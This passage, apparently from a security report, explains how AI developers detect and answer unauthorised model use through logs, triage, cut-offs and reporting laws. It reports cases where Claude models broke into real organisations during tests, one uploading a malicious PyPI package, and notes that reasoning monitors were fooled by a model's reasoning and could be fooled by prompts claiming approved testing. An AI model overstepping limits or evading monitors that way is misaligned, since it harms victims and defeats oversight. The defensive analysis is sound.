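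These results support the customers who worried about stored data, but they do not show that all providers leak, and Dragos has not named the three hosts. Moore recommends that companies run models on their own machines or, if they can't, deal directly with a major provider. His results are therefore weak evidence about the security of Anthropic's or OpenAI's own logs. No one can calculate an overall leak rate from them either, because a thief may copy a prompt without using the key in it.

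A shorter retention period would also not have prevented every theft. One host rejected some of the requests before they reached a model, yet attackers still got the keys. Moore inferred that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the host's systems. Even zero data retention would not protect prompts copied at that point.

A thief who breaks into a developer's 30-day log could get a month of prompts from every customer at once. If each customer holds its own data, as in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the thief has to break into each cloud account separately. But a customer with poor security may protect its prompts worse than the developer would have.

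After the trial, the AI routing service OpenRouter dropped three providers. It also removed 125 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, from its zero-retention list until they pass new checks. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter removed some of the endpoints only as a precaution and is adopting Moore's decoy tests itself. A bank could test its own provider the same way, by occasionally putting a decoy key in a prompt and watching for its use.

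## From alert to cut-off, investigation and report

A log entry leads to detection only if a rule checks it, an alert reaches someone, and that person has the authority to act. Without all three, a developer can store every request for years and still miss an intruder.

Delays at each stage add up. Suppose a program compares the access log with the permitted-user list once a night, so an unauthorised request waits 12 hours on average to be noticed. The alert then sits in a queue for 20 hours, the analyst needs 4 hours to reach the customer, and the only manager who may suspend an account is asleep for the next 8. The intruder keeps access for an average of 44 hours. Running the program every five minutes would save nearly 12 hours. Letting the analyst on duty revoke a credential would save another 8 and needs no new software.

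### Records that nobody had read

The clearest example of unread records concerns models that broke into computer systems during tests, not people who used a model without permission. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic decided to check its own stored tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The earliest was from April, so the evidence of it had gone unread for about three months.

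The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had watched some high-risk tests live, but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

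A sample can easily miss rare events. If a developer reviews a random 10% of its runs, it has a 10% chance of catching an incident confined to one run and a 34% chance of catching one spread over four. Two of the three incidents each involved a single run. Anthropic did not give the size of its sample.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic had a much fuller record of the incident, including the model's reasoning, but reacted much more slowly and did not examine the record until July.

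The July search missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic (2026) said the search had left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August, about seven months after the break-in, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. By Anthropic's account, the wider search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious, although the headline of Stan's article suggests that this search first uncovered them.

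A legal commentary on Mondaq about the July disclosure warns that logs no one queries serve only as a historical record. It advises companies to ask who reviews their logs, how often, and what triggers a review. In the case of Anthropic's tests, another company's announcement triggered the review.

### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Bloomberg reported that the Discord group used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks before the public found out. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives comparable figures for break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, from break-in to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outside organisations alerted them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, often to demand a ransom.

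Victims tend to learn of an intrusion later when they depend on outsiders to report it. A summary of the same research on longform.social, a secondary source, gives a median of 25 days for intrusions that outsiders reported and 9 days for those the victims found themselves.

Mandiant's median matches the two weeks in April by coincidence, and the two are only loosely comparable. Mandiant studied attacks on company networks, mostly by criminals and spies, rather than hobbyists trying out a model. The April access became public because somebody with first-hand knowledge talked to a reporter, so its length is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic's monitoring works. Mandiant's median also leaves out undiscovered intrusions, which may be the longest.

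North Korean IT workers may be a better comparison. They take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, so, like the contractor in April, they have real accounts and a reason to be connected. Their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as for espionage. Two weeks was short by that standard, and the Discord group might have continued for months if nobody had spoken to Bloomberg.

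### Deciding which alerts come first

Triage means sorting alerts by urgency. Most alerts can be false, so an analyst needs a quick way to find the few that are urgent. A good first check is the outcome field, which shows whether a request was answered or rejected. An answered request from an account without permission needs immediate attention, while a run of rejected requests can usually wait a few hours.

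The analyst should also consider what the account can reach. Suppose one alert has a 60% chance of being real but concerns a model on general sale, while another has a 10% chance and concerns Mythos. If the analyst considers an hour of unauthorised Mythos use 20 times as serious, the Mythos alert scores 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the other scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the analyst should handle the Mythos alert first.

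Triage can also go wrong when people dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic found this had happened with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company had been creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A developer could make account alerts harder to dismiss wrongly by requiring analysts to record their evidence, such as a phone call with the account owner, and having a second person recheck some dismissals.

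Even minor alerts can be urgent. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and passing the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He recommends treating routine malware alerts as signs of a second, more serious intrusion. No analyst can finish triage in 22 seconds, so only an automatic response could come in time. This finding is more relevant to a stolen API key, which a thief can copy to a whole forum at once, than to a friend who borrows Carla's laptop and may never pass the access on.

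### Asking the account's owner

Suppose an alert shows 240 requests from Carla's account last night, all from an unknown network. The analyst should phone her on the number the bank gave when it applied for access. An email would be less reliable, because an intruder who controls her mailbox could answer it.

The analyst should ask Carla what she was working on last night and where she was. The analyst can then compare her answers with the log. If the analyst only asks whether she used the model, Carla can say yes to protect a friend.

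If the developer's log shows only the bank's name, someone at the bank has to work out who made the requests. The person who checks may be involved, as Dan was, so the developer needs a second contact at each customer.

If nobody answers within a set time, such as two hours, the developer can pause the credential until the owner responds.

### Cutting off access

A developer can remove access at several levels.

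| Action | What it stops | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | The current connection, until the intruder signs in again | Nobody |
| Revoke a credential | Everyone who uses that key or device | Any program that uses the same credential |
| Suspend a user | All credentials in that person's name | Nobody, if each person has their own account |
| Remove the model from a workspace | All use of that model there | The rest of the team |
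| Suspend the organisation | All its use of the developer's models | Every employee, and any product built on the models |

The best choice is usually the narrowest action that reliably removes the intruder, but a narrow action can leave some access open. A one-hour credential may keep working after the bank closes the account, unless the developer checks each request against a list of revoked credentials. The intruder may also have created new credentials, as the thieves in HD Moore's trial tried to do. The developer should stop the account from creating credentials, revoke the existing ones, and then check the log of permission changes for any it missed.

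Cut-off, investigation and reporting are easier when each user has an individual sign-in. If a contractor's staff share one account, the developer can't remove one of them without cutting off the others. If users reach the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, the developer may also need that company to revoke the credential.

#### Acting at once or watching longer

A mistaken suspension harms a legitimate customer. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *H* the expected harm if an intruder keeps access during the investigation, and *L* the loss to a legitimate user who is cut off. Cutting off access has the lower expected cost when

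*p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*)

Suppose *H* is $50,000. If pausing Carla's credential overnight would cost the bank $500 in lost work, the developer should do it whenever *p* is above about 1%. If suspending the whole bank would cost $200,000, the developer should do it only when *p* is above 80%. A developer can therefore pause single credentials on weak evidence but needs strong evidence to suspend an organisation.

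*H* is the hardest number to estimate, because it could be almost nothing for somebody building websites and enormous for somebody attacking hospitals. *L* can also be larger than it looks. For example, suspending a security team that is using the model to fight off a break-in would help the attackers. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it cut off every legitimate customer.

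The main argument for watching longer is that a cut-off warns the intruder. An intruder who loses one of five accounts may change their behaviour on the other four before the developer finds those accounts. If Anthropic had waited before banning the first pool of accounts it linked to Alibaba, it might have found the second pool and banned both together. But the ban made the traffic move, and that may have exposed the second pool.

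While the developer watches, an unvetted person continues to use a model that the developer considers dangerous. The developer can reduce the risk by applying stricter classifiers to the account or switching it to a weaker model, although the intruder may notice. A fixed time limit, such as 24 hours, would keep the investigation from continuing indefinitely.

Good logs reduce the need to watch a suspicious account before cutting it off, because investigators can search past records for related accounts afterwards. The developer gains little by waiting when the case involves one borrowed sign-in, like Carla's. Waiting makes more sense for a suspected reseller with many accounts, particularly if the developer has only just turned on detailed logging.

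### Finding the first access and the other accounts

Before searching old logs, investigators should copy them to storage that the normal deletion schedule doesn't affect. They can then work backwards from what they know.

Suppose the requests on Carla's account came from her friend's home network on 17 November. The investigator searches for that network address and finds that it first appeared on 3 November. This is the earliest known access, but the friend may have used another network in October, so the investigator checks Carla's October records for other signs, such as the friend's browser version.

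Next, the investigator searches every other account for the same address and finds it on Ana's account on 9 November. Ana's records contain a second unfamiliar address, so the investigator searches for that too, and continues this way until a search finds nothing new. The investigator should give little weight to an address that many customers share, as when linking accounts to one operator.

Some logs are too large for anyone to read closely. Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. It then had Claude review those, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at a minute each.

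Such a search can miss a case at either stage. If the first scan keeps 95% of the relevant records and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the search finds 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of them. These percentages cover only the records that the investigators included in the search. The July search missed the January break-in because the investigators hadn't included the relevant records.

The reviewing model can also make mistakes because of what it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A human intruder could try to exploit this weakness by writing in every prompt that the work is an approved test. Investigators should therefore use sign-in records and network addresses, not claims in the prompts, to establish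 who was using an account.

### Logs that disappear before anyone looks

Many systems delete their oldest log entries to make room for new ones. In Help Net Security's interview *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue discusses incidents in which employees use AI tools without their employer's approval. She says the first records to disappear are likely to be firewall logs of connections to AI services. In Carla's case, those logs could show whether the requests came from a machine in the bank's office.

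Wityak also describes companies that took three days to discover that they couldn't find their logs, or had never kept them. Evidence that exists only in a laptop's memory is even easier to lose, because anything the user does can overwrite it. Investigators should therefore secure Carla's laptop early.

Mandiant considers the usual 90 days of log storage too short. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average. A company that kept logs for 90 days and discovered such an intrusion on day 393 would have lost the logs from the first 303 days. It might never learn how the attackers got in, and if it couldn't prove what they took, it might have to assume the worst and disclose that.

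Anthropic's 30-day storage of prompts and outputs would cover an intrusion of median length if investigators copied the records within about two weeks of discovering it. But at least half the espionage cases in Mandiant's data lasted 122 days or more, so a 30-day log would have lost at least the first 92 days of each.

Access logs are smaller and less sensitive than content logs, so a developer can keep them for much longer. If an entry takes up 500 bytes and customers send 10 million requests a day, a year of entries comes to about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The developer could keep these entries for two years and delete the prompts after 30 days. Once the prompts were deleted, it could still find out who had used the model, but not what they had used it for.

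In case an intruder deletes logs deliberately, Mandiant recommends sending copies to central storage immediately and raising an alert whenever a log unexpectedly stops.

### What a developer has to report

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. California's is SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The act's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of a reportable incident but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

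| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
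| Unauthorised use through an API, with no further harm | Not reportable | Not reportable |

Both laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The definition includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. Sending prompts through an API does not give the sender the model's weights, so on the reported facts the Discord group's access would not count under either law. Even the theft of Mythos's weights would not count under this part of the definition unless it resulted in death or injury.

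Unauthorised use could become reportable if it contributed to a catastrophe, for which both laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. If an intruder personally directed Mythos in an attack on a hospital and three patients died, the developer might not have to report it under either law.

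An earlier version of the New York State Senate bill went further, listing "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The National Law Review's summary of the Act before the 2026 amendment also listed it. The amendment removed it and became law on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), eleven days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model because it considered wider access dangerous, so the April access might have qualified under the old wording. Anthropic could have replied that people building websites had not increased the risk of critical harm.

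New York's deadline for reporting incidents that qualify depends partly on how quickly the developer triages its alerts. An unread alert probably doesn't give the developer a reasonable belief that anything has happened, so one that is slow to read it may get more time to report than one that investigates immediately. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI.

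The public may not learn of an incident even when a developer reports it. California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader in one respect, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to report these breaches and other serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, with the first report on a breach due within five days. Unauthorised use through an API might also qualify if the breach was serious enough, but a borrowed account used to build websites probably would not.

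Contractors and customers generally fall outside the American laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's rules do not treat companies as frontier developers if they only use or host other companies' models. A contractor like the one in the April case would therefore have no duty under the RAISE Act to report that an employee had shared access. The developer can create that duty by contract. The commentary on Mondaq recommends checking whether vendor agreements require notice of incidents that start in the vendor's systems. A contract could require notice within 24 hours and a copy of the sign-in logs before the contractor's system deletes them.
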